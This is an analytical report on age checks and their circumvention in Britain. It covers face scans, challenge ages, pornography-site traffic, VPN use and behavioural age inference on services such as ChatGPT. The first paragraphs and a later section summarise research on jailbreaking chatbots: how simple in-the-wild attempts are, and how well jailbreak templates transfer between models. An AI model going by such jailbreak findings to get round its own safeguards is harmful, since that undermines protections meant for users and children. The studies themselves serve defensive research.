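Older data suggest that a jailbreak doesn't have to be clever. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, drew on 2.2 million conversations with chatbots and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chat. They found that harmful replies fell in June 2023, around the time of a model update, while users' attempts stayed much the same. But they counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt whenever software rated the user's side as toxic, so their figures include people who were merely being crude. If the main finding is right, beginners can use most of these methods as easily as experts.

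The number of teenagers who take part is harder to estimate. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, draws on posts from many Reddit forums. It uses 2,254 posts from the main forum for Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. Another 47 came from a forum about using the service without its filter, and 10 from one for ChatGPT jailbreaks. These counts reflect what the researchers were looking for as well as where teenagers spend their time, but a study of only specialist jailbreak forums would probably miss most of what teenagers write about chatbots.

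### Making a method hard to pass on

Safeguards differ in how well they keep workarounds from spreading, which is separate from how well they resist a single determined user. Giving a false birth date is the easiest workaround to share because a child can explain it in one sentence and it works for everybody. Asking an older brother to do an age scan is also easy to explain, but it only works for children who have a willing older brother. Designers can aim for checks that a child can't get past just by knowing the method.

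One way is to vary the challenge. If a face check requires a different sequence of movements each time, a recording of somebody else's scan is much less useful. The variation has to be large. According to Gizmodo, one of the checks that Warren passed required a movement, but it was simple enough for the game character to make. But harder and less predictable requests take longer and cause more honest users to fail, especially people with disabilities that affect movement. Many honest users also need several tries at an ordinary scan, so a company can't treat every repeated attempt as an attack.

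Variation seems to help less with chatbots. In principle, a developer could give users differently trained versions of a model, so that a prompt that works for one person fails for the next. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models and compared 91 jailbreak templates to see how much random differences in training matter. When they repeated a model's main training from a different random starting point, the most effective template stayed the same in only 27% of comparisons. When they repeated only the later stage that teaches the model to refuse, it stayed the same in 67%.

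A person with a shared prompt doesn't need the best one. The prompts that worked most often on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model trained on the same data. This suggests that repeating the main training, the most expensive part of building a model, would barely slow the spread of a good prompt. Commercial models are far larger, though, and may behave differently.

A service can also tie each pass to one account, so that a child who has passed can't give the result to a friend. But an adult can still do the scan for one child after another. To prevent that, the service would have to keep some record of faces and check whether each one had already passed for another account. Adults who want to keep their identity separate from what they do online would have good reason to object. The check would also block people who have two accounts for innocent reasons.

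How quickly a company can fix an age check or filter depends partly on where the check runs. If it runs on the company's own servers, engineers can change it once and everyone gets the new version on their next attempt. A check built into a phone or an app may have to wait for an update. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of security flaws in Android phones, found that published fixes for the core of the operating system took a median of 21.5 days to reach the monthly Android versions of that core. They took a median of 181 days to reach Google's own Pixel phones, although that figure is based on only eight cases. Age-check software may update faster, but a method that started with 10 users and doubled every three days would have about 1,400 users after 21.5 days.

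Running an age check on a server gives users less privacy. When Discord tested face scans in 2025, it told reporters that its supplier's software ran on the user's device, so nobody collected biometric data. A company that moves the scan to its servers can fix it faster and notice when the same fake face appears repeatedly, but users have to send it pictures of their faces.

Even if the company fixes the flaw instantly, the 80 people who had used the method by day 9 can keep their accounts unless they are checked again. If the company can't tell which users cheated, it has to re-check the honest adults too. Among the children in DSIT's survey who had got round a check, 34% of those who had used a VPN and 25% of the others said that regular re-checks would make them less likely to do it again.

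## Age checks at the point of entry

A child can type any birthday, so a strong age check requires something harder to fake, such as a face, a passport, a credit card or proof of having passed a check elsewhere. Ofcom's *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance* lists methods that the regulator considers capable of reliably telling children from adults, and others that it doesn't. All 32 services that Ofcom examined for its July 2026 report offered at least one of the seven methods it accepts, and they offered three on average. Face scans made up 68% of completed checks on the pornography sites in the sample.

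### What goes in and what stays behind

In a face scan, the user looks into the phone's camera while software checks that a live person is there. A second program then estimates the user's age, and the service compares the estimate with its threshold. A user whose estimate falls below it usually has to try another method. Afterwards the service needs to keep only the result. Two social media companies told Ofcom that their scans run entirely on the user's device, which passes on little more than the outcome, the time and the method. A supplier to one pornography company keeps images of faces and documents for up to an hour. The scan can go wrong if the software misjudges the user's age, accepts a fake face, or correctly estimates the age of someone other than the user.

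For a document check, the user uploads a photo of her passport or driving licence and a new photo of herself. Software reads the date of birth and compares the two faces. This gives her exact age if the document is genuine and belongs to her. Few services that used this method explained to Ofcom how they tested whether documents were genuine, and AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, reported that people had used fake driving licences generated online. A girl could also submit her older sister's passport, and the software might mistake her for her sister.

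A credit card check relies on the bank having already confirmed that the cardholder is an adult. In Britain only adults can hold a credit card, so the service only has to establish that the card isn't a debit card and that the user controls it. To confirm control, the bank can ask the cardholder to approve the request. The check fails if a parent approves it for the child, or leaves a card and an unlocked phone within the child's reach. Eight in ten people who had watched pornography online told Ofcom that they would be uncomfortable proving their age this way on a pornography site.

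With a customer's consent, a bank can also tell a site whether she is over 18. According to Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement*, the site doesn't receive her date of birth or anything else. Some suppliers need only an email address, which they look up in the records of organisations such as banks and utility companies. One pornography company offered its users five methods but no face scan, and 55% of completed checks used email.

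Any of these checks can produce a stored credential, a reusable record that someone has passed. The record may be a note on the user's account or an entry in a digital identity app, whose provider checks her passport once and then tells other sites that she is an adult. The number of checks at Ofcom's 32 services peaked in August 2025 and then fell, probably because many of the services had stored the results. Most of the services said they don't routinely check the same user again. German law is stricter about the most harmful material, including hardcore pornography. Lueks and colleagues explain that approved systems there must authenticate the user each time she returns.

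A stored credential stops working as a safeguard when someone else has it. So far, few people have one that works across many sites. Digital identity apps accounted for only 2% of completed checks on the pornography services, and one company stopped offering them after a week because users were giving up partway through the check.

### How much a safety margin helps

Suppose that a face scan is right on average, but that its estimates are normally distributed around the true age with a standard deviation of 3 years. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within 3 years of the truth. If *a* is the user's true age and *m* is the pass mark, her chance of passing is

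1 − Φ((*m* − *a*)/3),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For a girl who has just turned 15 and a pass mark of 18, *z* is 1 and her chance is about 16%. The table gives the results for other marks.

| Pass mark | A 15-year-old passes | A 17-year-old passes | A 20-year-old fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37% | 63% | 9% |
| 18 | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| 21 | 2% | 9% | 63% |
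| 25 | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 95% |

If the legal limit is 18, setting a challenge age of 21 cuts the 15-year-old's chance of passing from 16% to 2%. This means changing one setting, yet only about two-thirds of the services with face scans told Ofcom that they used a challenge age. The most common choice was 21, and the highest was 25. Four of the five social media services that put adult material behind a face scan had no challenge age.

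Setting the challenge age above the minimum age means that many young adults fail the check. A 20-year-old fails a challenge age of 21 about 63% of the time and a challenge age of 25 about 95% of the time. She can still get in by showing a document or a card, but those are the methods many people least want to use.

A child who fails can also try again. If the tries were independent, a 15-year-old with about an 84% chance of failing a check set at 18 would have about a 58% chance of passing at least once in five tries (1 − 0.84⁵). With a challenge age of 21, her chance would be about 11%.

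Real tries are not independent, because part of the error comes from the face itself. If a girl looks young for her age, the software will probably underestimate her age every time, and only the error from lighting, angle and expression will change between scans. If all of the error came from her face, five tries at a threshold of 18 would be no better than one, and her chance of passing would stay at 16%. If her face and the scanning conditions contributed equally to the variance, her chance would be about 41%.

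But children also vary how they do the scan. The boy in the Australian focus groups who scanned his face in the dark and sucked in his cheeks was trying to raise his age estimate. If tricks like that work, five varied attempts could succeed more often than five independent ones. Some services limit the number of tries or make the user wait between them, and others withdraw the face scan after repeated failures.

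Actual error rates can be worse than in this example. *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, cites trial data in which age estimation software had false positive rates of 25% to 73% among age groups under 16. A false positive here presumably means that the software passed a child who was too young. The 25% rate is unsurprising, since a 14-year-old in the example passes a mark of 16 about that often. The 73% rate is more worrying because it suggests that some of the software consistently overestimated ages in that group. If a scan were as likely to guess too low as too high, a child below the pass mark would pass no more than half the time. More careful scanning wouldn't fix consistent overestimation, but a higher pass mark or better training data might.

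Several services told Ofcom that independent bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had tested or certified their suppliers. Such tests can show how well software judges a set of photographs, but they are less useful for predicting how well it works on a 14-year-old who has been watching videos on how to beat it. Few of the services could show that they had systematically tested their systems in real use.

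### The right age for the wrong person

Liveness detection, which checks for a live person, is the main defence against photos and recordings. Of the 29 services in Ofcom's sample that used face scans, 25 said explicitly that they had it. A service that switches it off to make sign-up easier may let a child in with a photo of her father.

However, liveness detection does not stop an adult from taking the scan for a young person. A 27-year-old brother is a live person, and in the example above he would pass a challenge age of 21 about 98% of the time, even though it stops nearly all 15-year-olds. A more accurate scan would make him even more likely to pass.

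Ofcom mentions that adults can also help without doing the scan, by lending a child their ID or card details or by sharing an account they have already verified. One adult it interviewed about the new rules predicted that children would "just get someone else to log in on their behalf". A document check is better than a face scan at stopping a child who has taken her mother's passport without asking, because the child's face has to match the photo. If her mother is willing to sit in front of the camera, the document check is no better than the face scan.

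Someone with a verified account can also lend or sell it, and the new user inherits the verified age. An adult who wanted to get into children's chat on Roblox, for example, might want an account verified as a child's. A face scan at sign-up would offer no protection after such a sale.

Ofcom suggests repeating the check when something looks suspicious, such as a new login. This should work better against sold accounts than against children who get help at home. A buyer has probably never met the seller and can't easily ask for another scan, but a girl whose brother helped her the first time can ask him again.

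Services can look for children who get past an age check, but they don't seem to find many. Four dating services told Ofcom that, of the people who completed an age check, user reports and automatic detection later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18. This could mean that the checks worked very well, or that hardly anyone notices the children who get through.

The second explanation looks more likely for dating apps. Audience tracking by the research company Ipsos found that 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who were online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the new duties took effect. Visitors spent an average of between one and four hours over the month, depending on the app, which is longer than a failed face scan takes. The December sample included only 118 teenagers, so 12% is about 14 people. But by the services'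 own account, two of the four had no liveness detection and more than one had no challenge age, which could explain how teenagers got through. Ofcom says the services have since begun to add both.

### What changed on pornography sites

The evidence is clearer for pornography sites, because the law requires them to keep children out altogether. Ofcom found that by June 2026 all of the ten most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks, as did 64 of the top 100, up from 41 the previous August. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 were open to anyone.

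A site's age check may not satisfy the law. In September, Ofcom (2026) announced that it was investigating whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, had met its duty to keep children away from pornography. The investigation is a reason not to treat all ten sites as secure, though it doesn't prove that Pornhub's checks failed.

The best evidence on children is Ofcom's tracking study, which followed 701 children for 28 days each. It found that 8% of 8- to 14-year-olds visited a pornography site. Of their visits to these sites, 65% lasted less than 10 seconds and 87% less than 30. The children may have left because the site asked for ID, or because they had opened the page by accident.

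Five of the children who visited pornography sites had also done so in an earlier round of tracking, before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, which fits Ofcom's view that checks deter children from the sites that use them. But four of the five visited more pornography sites than before. A 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub in the first round went to 25 sites in the second.

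Another 14-year-old boy searched for pornography and for ways around the checks. For 25 minutes he went back and forth between Google and 15 pornography sites, often leaving within a minute. He then stayed for a minute and 35 seconds on a page of a site that had no check. The checks on other sites delayed him but probably didn't keep him from what he was looking for, because not every site had one.

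Across the whole study, children visited 257 pornography sites, and 121 of those sites (47%) had no age check and displayed pornography freely. About 4% of the children in the study reached at least one of the 121, and Ofcom thinks they most likely saw pornography there.

Where a site puts its age check also matters. Some sites show a blank page until visitors pass the check, while others first show blurred or supposedly harmless pictures. Children spent less time on sites with a blank page and much longer on those that showed clear images. A site that showed images first may still have turned children away, but it had to make sure that nothing it displayed before the check was pornographic.

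### Where the visitors went

Many visitors to pornography sites did not complete the new checks. Ofcom used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb to compare sites that introduced checks in July 2025 with sites that never did. Daily visitors fell sharply at the sites with checks and stayed roughly level, on average, at those without. But ten of the 17 sites without checks grew, and one went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

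Estimated daily visitors across about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, so not everyone who left the first group went to the second. Some probably gave up or watched less. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, found that 47% of the adults it surveyed had cut down on pornography since the checks began. Others will have disappeared from the British figures because they were already connected through a VPN. The data can't separate adults from children, so they don't show how many children did each of these things.

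American researchers have seen the same movement after states passed age-check laws. Ofcom cites two 2026 studies of visits to the sites, one by Agarwal and colleagues and one by Brown, Davis and Pope. Both found that users had moved from sites with checks to sites without them. Lang and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in people's searches. The British evidence therefore fits a wider pattern in which checks reduce total use but also send some users to sites that ignore the law.

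Losing visitors because of age checks can be expensive for a site that relies on advertising, which gives it a reason to ignore the requirement. The checks themselves are cheap, at a median of about 6 pence each for the companies Ofcom examined. Among the 200 or so most popular pornography sites, around 90% of those with the most traffic had checks, compared with 25% or fewer of those with the least. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling as sites without them have become more popular.

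Enforcement can reduce the number of sites without age checks, but many remain. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into companies running 88 adult sites, and 73% of those sites had either added checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven companies, with the largest fine at £1.35 million. Search engines also matter, since 62% of the children who visited pornography sites had reached one directly from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom ran general searches for pornography in May 2026, a third of the results on Google's first page led to sites with no protection. The share on Bing a month later was 54%, but Ofcom used different methods for the two and warns against comparing them.

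VPN use rose at the same time and has not fallen back. About 1.2 million people in Britain used a VPN app each day before 25 July 2025, and Ofcom now puts the figure at 2.2 million. Ofcom's earlier analysis, which used another company's data, showed a spike followed by a decline, and reports based on it are out of date.

Children probably account for only a small part of the increase. In a survey of 11- to 17-year-olds in March 2026, a quarter said they had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5% said they had used one to reach material or features meant for older people. Britain has between five and six million children in that age range, so 5% is at most about 300,000. Even if all of them used a VPN every day, and none had done so before the checks, they would explain less than a third of the extra million users. Some children will not have admitted it, but they would have to outnumber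 those who did by more than two to one to explain the whole increase.

Checks on pornography sites have had little visible effect on how much harmful material children see overall. In spring 2025, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom that they had come across at least one kind of harmful content online in the past four weeks, and by the end of the year 73% did. The chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee raised this lack of change with witnesses during its examination of the Online Safety Act (*Oral evidence*, 2026). These figures aren't a fair test of entry checks alone, because they also cover bullying, violence and dangerous stunts, and children see much of this content on social media that they are allowed to use.

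### Moving the line to 16

Britain's plan to keep under-16s off social media makes age checks harder. At the technology secretary's request, the regulator Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October. Ofcom accepts four methods at that age: photo ID matching, digital identity services, bank-based checks and facial age estimation. Stanciuc says credit card, mobile network and email checks were dropped from the list because they can only show that someone is 18 or over. Platforms can still offer them to adults.

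The face scan is the weakest of the four. In the example with an error of 3 years, a 15-year-old passes an age threshold of 16 about 37% of the time if there is no margin. A challenge age of 19 would reduce that to 9%, but 84% of those who had just turned 16 would also fail. They would need to prove their age another way, often with a document.

According to Stanciuc, Ofcom estimates that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds hold photo ID such as a passport or driving licence, and that about 90% have a bank account. Reports differ on how many lack a document. Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives its figure in the title, while VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) puts the number with neither a passport nor a driving licence at 150,000. A rule meant for younger children could therefore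 keep many teenagers off social media they are legally allowed to use, at least until they get a document.

Ofcom doesn't expect the checks to keep every child out. Jackson (2026) quotes the assessment in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*: "no age assurance method is completely robust against circumvention by children". Platforms will have to take practical steps to prevent it, and Ofcom will publish a report on circumvention within twelve months of the ban taking effect. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, compared the ban to alcohol laws, which have not ended underage drinking. The comparison seems especially apt when adults pass the checks on children's behalf, since many teenagers get alcohol from someone old enough to buy it.

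The comparison with alcohol works less well for displacement. Every shop that sells beer is under the same law, but a teenager who can't use TikTok may find a smaller service that the ban doesn't cover. Stanciuc reports that the ban will apply to ten of the biggest platforms. CMS's *The UK social media ban for children*, a law firm's briefing, warns that the ban could push young people towards less regulated parts of the internet. The pornography figures make that risk credible but can't show its size, because a pornography site is much easier to replace than a social network.

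### The privacy objection

A site can't identify children without learning something about its adult users too. Jackson points out that many adults object to giving biometric or financial data to companies they have never heard of to keep using services they have used for years. The objection is especially strong for pornography, because a leak could connect a person's name with what they watch. One participant in Ofcom's interviews said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website".

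In October 2025 Discord disclosed a breach involving 5CA, an outside customer service firm. The breach may have exposed the government ID photos of about 70,000 users, which 5CA had been using to review age appeals. Users had sent them in because they disagreed with the result of an age check or couldn't get through it.

The usual reply is that age checks don't have to work like this. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, say that services must comply with both safety and privacy law. A face scan can stay on the user's phone, and a bank can confirm that its customer is an adult without giving her name. Some newer systems use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a user prove she is over 18 without revealing anything else. AVPA says the system involved in the breach was never designed for sensitive data, and that collecting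 less would have reduced the harm.

Many adults won't face a new age check on social media, according to the government's *Fact sheet new rules to protect children online*. They will be exempt if, for example, their account is more than 16 years old or has a credit card connected to it. These adults won't have to hand over anything new, but only because the platform already holds a lot of information about them.

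A well-designed check can reveal very little, but users have no good way of telling which checks are well designed. One large social media company told Ofcom that it had built its own system partly because it couldn't have verified outside suppliers' claims about theirs. If a company with its own engineers can't do that, a person looking at a pop-up on a pornography site can't either. The most private methods also tend to be only the first step. A 20-year-old who fails a face scan on her own phone may have to upload her passport next, and a higher challenge age sends more people like her to that second step. Some of the protection for 15-year-olds therefore reduces young adults' privacy.

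Distrust of age checks also makes them less effective. In Ofcom's survey of people who watch pornography online, 96% of those who had ways of bypassing age checks raised at least one concern about personal data. Adults with such concerns help create demand for VPNs and sites without age checks, which children can then use too.

Better privacy can also make it harder to stop people sharing their credentials. Lueks and colleagues say that European data protection law pushes designers away from central databases of identity documents and towards pseudonymous age tokens, which confirm an age without giving a name. These tokens are much safer if someone breaks into the system. But if a site learns only that the holder of a token is over 18, and can't link one visit to the next, it can't detect that a class of 14-year-olds is using one adult's token. Designers can lock the token to a single phone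 and require the owner's fingerprint each time. This would stop copies from circulating without revealing the owner's identity to the site, but a parent could still unlock the token for their child.

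## Guessing age from behaviour

An older brother can pass a face scan for his 14-year-old sister, but the way she uses the account may still suggest her age. Age inference software analyses activity on an account, estimates whether the user is a minor, and restricts the account if she probably is. She doesn't have to show her face or a document unless she disputes the result or does something that triggers a further check.

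### From signals to a restricted account

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age inference, which it calls "age prediction", on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The process starts with signals, which are facts about an account that may hint at its owner's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists how long the account has existed, the times of day it is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. None of these signals proves a user's age by itself. For example, a 40-year-old who asks about quadratic equations at four in the afternoon may be helping her son.

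A statistical model then combines the signals into a score, which can be read as the estimated probability that the user is under 18. OpenAI has not explained how it calculates the score. Developers normally set the weight of each signal by training such a model on accounts whose owners' ages they believe they know.

The company also has to choose a threshold, the score above which it treats someone as a minor. An account above it goes into a restricted mode called ChatGPT for Teens, which limits sexual roleplay and some other material. The user keeps her account and receives an email and a prompt to verify her age. OpenAI says it will "default to a safer experience" when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

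An adult in teen mode can appeal by proving her age through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or, as in Italy, both. Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Not every account can use this process, but OpenAI says that adults moved into teen mode by a new prediction can use it at any time.

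Social media companies were using similar systems before OpenAI. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* describes OpenAI's and YouTube's models as the same category of system. Of the nine social media services in Ofcom's July 2026 report, four relied on inference as their first layer of age assurance after asking users for a birth date, and all four had built their own models. The other five asked for a face scan or another active check only when a user tried to open adult material.

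The four services may themselves require a stronger check when the model's estimate is uncertain, or when a user tries to open restricted material, behaves in a way that doesn't fit her stated age, or tries to change her age settings. She can then usually choose a method, such as a face scan, photo ID, a credit card or an email-based check.

Each service also has to decide what to do with users whose age its model hasn't yet estimated. Ofcom says that a service relying on inference must protect all of them as if they were children, including those who entered an adult birth date. Otherwise, a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date has full access until the model identifies her as a child. The drawback is that every new adult user starts with restrictions.

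### What the threshold does

Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, and 10 million of them belong to minors. If its system catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it restricts 8 million minors and 4.5 million adults, and misses 2 million minors.

The system is right about 95% of adults, yet adults own 36% of the restricted accounts. This happens because the service has nine adults for every minor, so a small error rate among adults produces a large number of errors. If *p* is the share of accounts that belong to minors, *s* the share of minors the system catches and *f* the share of adults it wrongly flags, then the share of restricted accounts that belong to adults is

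*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*).

With the same software, adults would own 6% of the restricted accounts on a gaming platform where half the users were minors, but 75% on an office tool where 2% of users were minors. A company that tests its model on one product can't assume that it will restrict mostly minors on another.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table assumes that minors' and adults' scores each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, with averages about 2.5 standard deviations apart to match the 80% and 5% in the example.

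| Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults' share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 4.4 million | 0.9 million | 14% |
| 80% | 2 million | 4.5 million | 36% |
| 90% | 1 million | 10.3 million | 53% |
| 95% | 0.5 million | 18 million | 65% |
| 99% | 0.1 million | 39 million | 80% |

Lowering the threshold to catch 90% of minors instead of 80% protects another million minors and restricts another 5.8 million adults. Going from 90% to 95% protects only half a million more minors and restricts 7.7 million more adults, or about 15 adults for each minor. This ratio rises because the minors still missed are those who behave most like adults. To reduce both errors at once, the company needs a better model or more informative signals, and getting those signals usually means collecting more data.

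The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can still use it for most things while they appeal, so OpenAI can tolerate making that mistake fairly often. A service that locked out everyone above the threshold would shut out 4.5 million adults in the example, and would probably come under pressure to raise the threshold. Guessing age from behaviour is therefore much better suited to deciding who gets a restricted mode than to deciding who is banned.

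### Why one lie is not enough

British children who get round age checks mostly do it by giving a false birth date. Guessing age from behaviour is meant to catch this, because it treats the stated age as only one signal among several. OpenAI, for example, can move an account into teen mode even if its owner claimed to be 30.

Inference models also usually produce a new age estimate for every user at frequent intervals. Ofcom left these estimates out of its count of 69 million age checks because they would have far outnumbered the rest. A girl can look serious for the few seconds that a face scan lasts, but she may have to behave like an adult for months to fool an inference model. If she buys an account from an adult, the change in behaviour may give her away.

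Inference may also drive fewer teenagers to other services than a check at the point of entry. A teenager in a restricted mode keeps her account and saved conversations, so she has less reason to leave than if she had been turned away. Most adults are also spared a check. In the example, 85.5 million of the 90 million adults would not have to show a face or a passport. The four services told Ofcom that they chose this approach partly for privacy and proportionality, and that it lets them adapt the whole service to a user's age.

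But this approach also intrudes on privacy, because the model has to analyse everyone's behaviour to spare most people a check. Biometric Update objects that such a system is always accumulating data, which the company can also use to improve its model. It is hard to say whether this is more intrusive than a face scan, which collects something very personal but only once. Inference mostly uses data the company already holds, but it does so continuously and for a new purpose.

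Repeated checking also gives the system more chances to mistake adults for teenagers. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of unflagged adults each week, about 5% of them would be put in teen mode at some point within a year. In practice, it would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as night-shift workers or teachers who spend their evenings on school subjects.

### Ways round a behavioural guess

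A new account has no history, so the model has little evidence of the user's age. Suppose a system catches a fifth of the undetected minors each week. About half of the original group would still be undetected after three weeks, and about a tenth after ten. If the service gave new users full access, a child could open another account whenever the system caught her and would hardly ever be restricted. A cautious default removes that advantage. OpenAI says it has one, but it also describes accounts moving into teen mode after their owners had used the adult version, so at least some people it suspects of being minors have had adult access first.

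Shared accounts cause a different problem. If a father and his 12-year-old daughter use the same account, a single score has to cover them both. If he uses it more, her half-hour in the evening may make little difference to the score. If she uses it more, he may end up in teen mode, and when he proves his age to turn it off, it is turned off for her as well.

Inference is weaker still for people who don't log in, because a service can't easily connect one visit with the next. Two of the four services told Ofcom that they keep sensitive and harmful material from everyone who is logged out, which removes the need to guess those users' ages.

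Teenagers can also learn what the system looks for. OpenAI has published its main signals, and the account settings show whether ChatGPT currently treats the user as under 18. Adults need this information to understand and contest a mistake, but it also lets a 15-year-old see whether her attempts to seem older have worked. She would find out more slowly than with a face scan, which gives a result at once. If her category changed, she wouldn't know whether it was because she had changed her topics or her hours, or because the account had got older. That should make it harder for students to share reliable tips, though it won't stop them sharing rumours.

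Appealing is probably the easiest way for a minor to get out of teen mode. The appeal is an ordinary age check, so an adult can take the selfie for them. If one in 20 of the restricted minors in the example found an adult to do this, 400,000 would leave teen mode, and the number of minors with adult access would rise from 2 million to 2.4 million. Some older teenagers might pass without help. With the 3-year error used earlier to illustrate face scans, a 17-year-old would be judged 18 or over about 37% of the time.

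Once a user has appealed and verified her age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her ChatGPT account. This is good for adults who dislike profiling, since they only have to prove their age once. But a teenager whose older brother takes the selfie for her also escapes the continuing check, which was the main advantage of inferring age from behaviour over checking it once at entry. OpenAI could keep running the model on verified accounts and ask for a new selfie if the behaviour changed sharply, but then it would still be profiling adults who had proved their age.

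When a teenager is moved to an adult account by mistake, correcting it depends on the teenager. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* advises parents to talk with their child about verifying their age. Parents can't do it for them. That prevents a parent from passing the check on a child's behalf, at least officially, but it also means that a 16-year-old who likes having adult access must volunteer the evidence that will end it. Even if he does, his parents may have to reconnect their parental controls to his account.

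### Ofcom's "serious doubts"

Ofcom has never accepted age inference as capable of being highly effective. In January 2025 it ruled the method out for pornography sites and other services dedicated to harmful material, because a child has to use the service for a while before the model can infer their age. It thought inference might in theory work on services that children are allowed to use, but in April 2025 it left the method off its approved list for lack of evidence. Ofcom told companies that wanted to rely on inference to consider how to show that it detected a significant proportion of children, how long it took, and how children were protected in the meantime.

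For its July 2026 report, Ofcom tested the four services' systems indirectly. It asked each company how many users it was applying child protections to, and compared the answers with its own estimates, built from several sources, of how many children used each service. The companies' numbers did not consistently match Ofcom's estimates, and in some cases were consistently lower. Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users.

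This is weaker evidence than an error rate. Ofcom's estimates included children who used a service without logging in, while the companies mostly counted accounts, and Ofcom accepts that this could explain at least part of the gap. A child with three accounts would also count once in Ofcom's estimates and perhaps three times in the companies' figures. Ofcom did not name the services or publish the size of the differences when it reported this result.

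However, the comparison may make the companies' systems look more effective than they are, because a count of restricted users includes adults wrongly flagged as minors. In the earlier example, the system restricts 12.5 million accounts on a service with 10 million minors, so its total looks more than sufficient even though it has missed 2 million of those minors. If a company's total falls well below the true number of children, the system has probably missed even more children than the gap suggests, because some of the users it restricted are adults.

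Children's own reports are of limited help here. Among 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile, 11% told Ofcom they had lost access to something since July 2025, and 16% said they had seen less upsetting or inappropriate material over the same period. These shares are small, but a child may not notice when a model moves them to a tamer feed.

Ofcom said in *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) that its evidence reinforced its "long-standing, serious doubts" about some models that infer age from behaviour. It told companies that use inference to meet their child protection duties to switch to an approved method without delay or prove that their current one is highly effective. It also said that current inference methods could not support a ban on under-16s because they cannot stop a child at the point of entry.

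Ofcom had particular concerns about TikTok and opened a formal investigation into the company in July. The case, described in *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026), concerns whether TikTok adequately protects children from harmful content, including by using age assurance that reliably identifies them. Opening a case does not mean Ofcom has found a breach. A breach could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised an update in October, but no decision appears to be public yet.

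TikTok rejects the criticism. The Record's *UK investigates TikTok for alleged age-verification lapses, exposing kids to online harms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the company's inference technology advanced and "in line with major industry peers", and was confident that TikTok met its legal obligations. Ofcom (2026) reports that in May TikTok and YouTube also maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. Being in line with its peers is a weak defence for TikTok because the regulator doubts several companies' systems, and the quoted statement contains no figures to answer those doubts.

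The Information Commissioner's Office takes a position between the two. According to Ofcom, it allows a service with a robust age gate to use inference to find children under 13 who have got past the gate, if the service can show that the method is effective, necessary and proportionate. The service may not use inference to make up for a weak or missing gate. This seems sensible, because inference is better at detecting the failures of an earlier check than at replacing that check.

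Adults are easier to recognise than 15-year-olds, for whom there is no signal comparable to a very old account. Britain's planned ban will exempt some adults on evidence of this kind. One service in Ofcom's sample took an account created before 2012 as a sign that the user was an adult, which is hard to dispute unless the account has changed hands or a parent opened it for a small child.

### Missing error rates and misplaced adults

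OpenAI has published no error rates for its age prediction model, saying only that the model is "not perfect" and that it is working to improve it. There appear to be no published error rates for the four social media systems either.

The only error rate in circulation comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* both take the figure from that report, so they don't confirm each other. The Decoder also puts the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. At a 12% error rate, the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults.

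The figure attracted attention because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text chats. Its advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, partly because members thought minors would inevitably find ways round the protections. In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems.

A miss rate of 12% is lower than the 20% in the worked example, but judging the system also requires knowing how often it mistakes adults for minors. OpenAI could have reached 12% with an accurate model, or with a poor one and a threshold low enough to restrict many adults. The rate may also have changed since.

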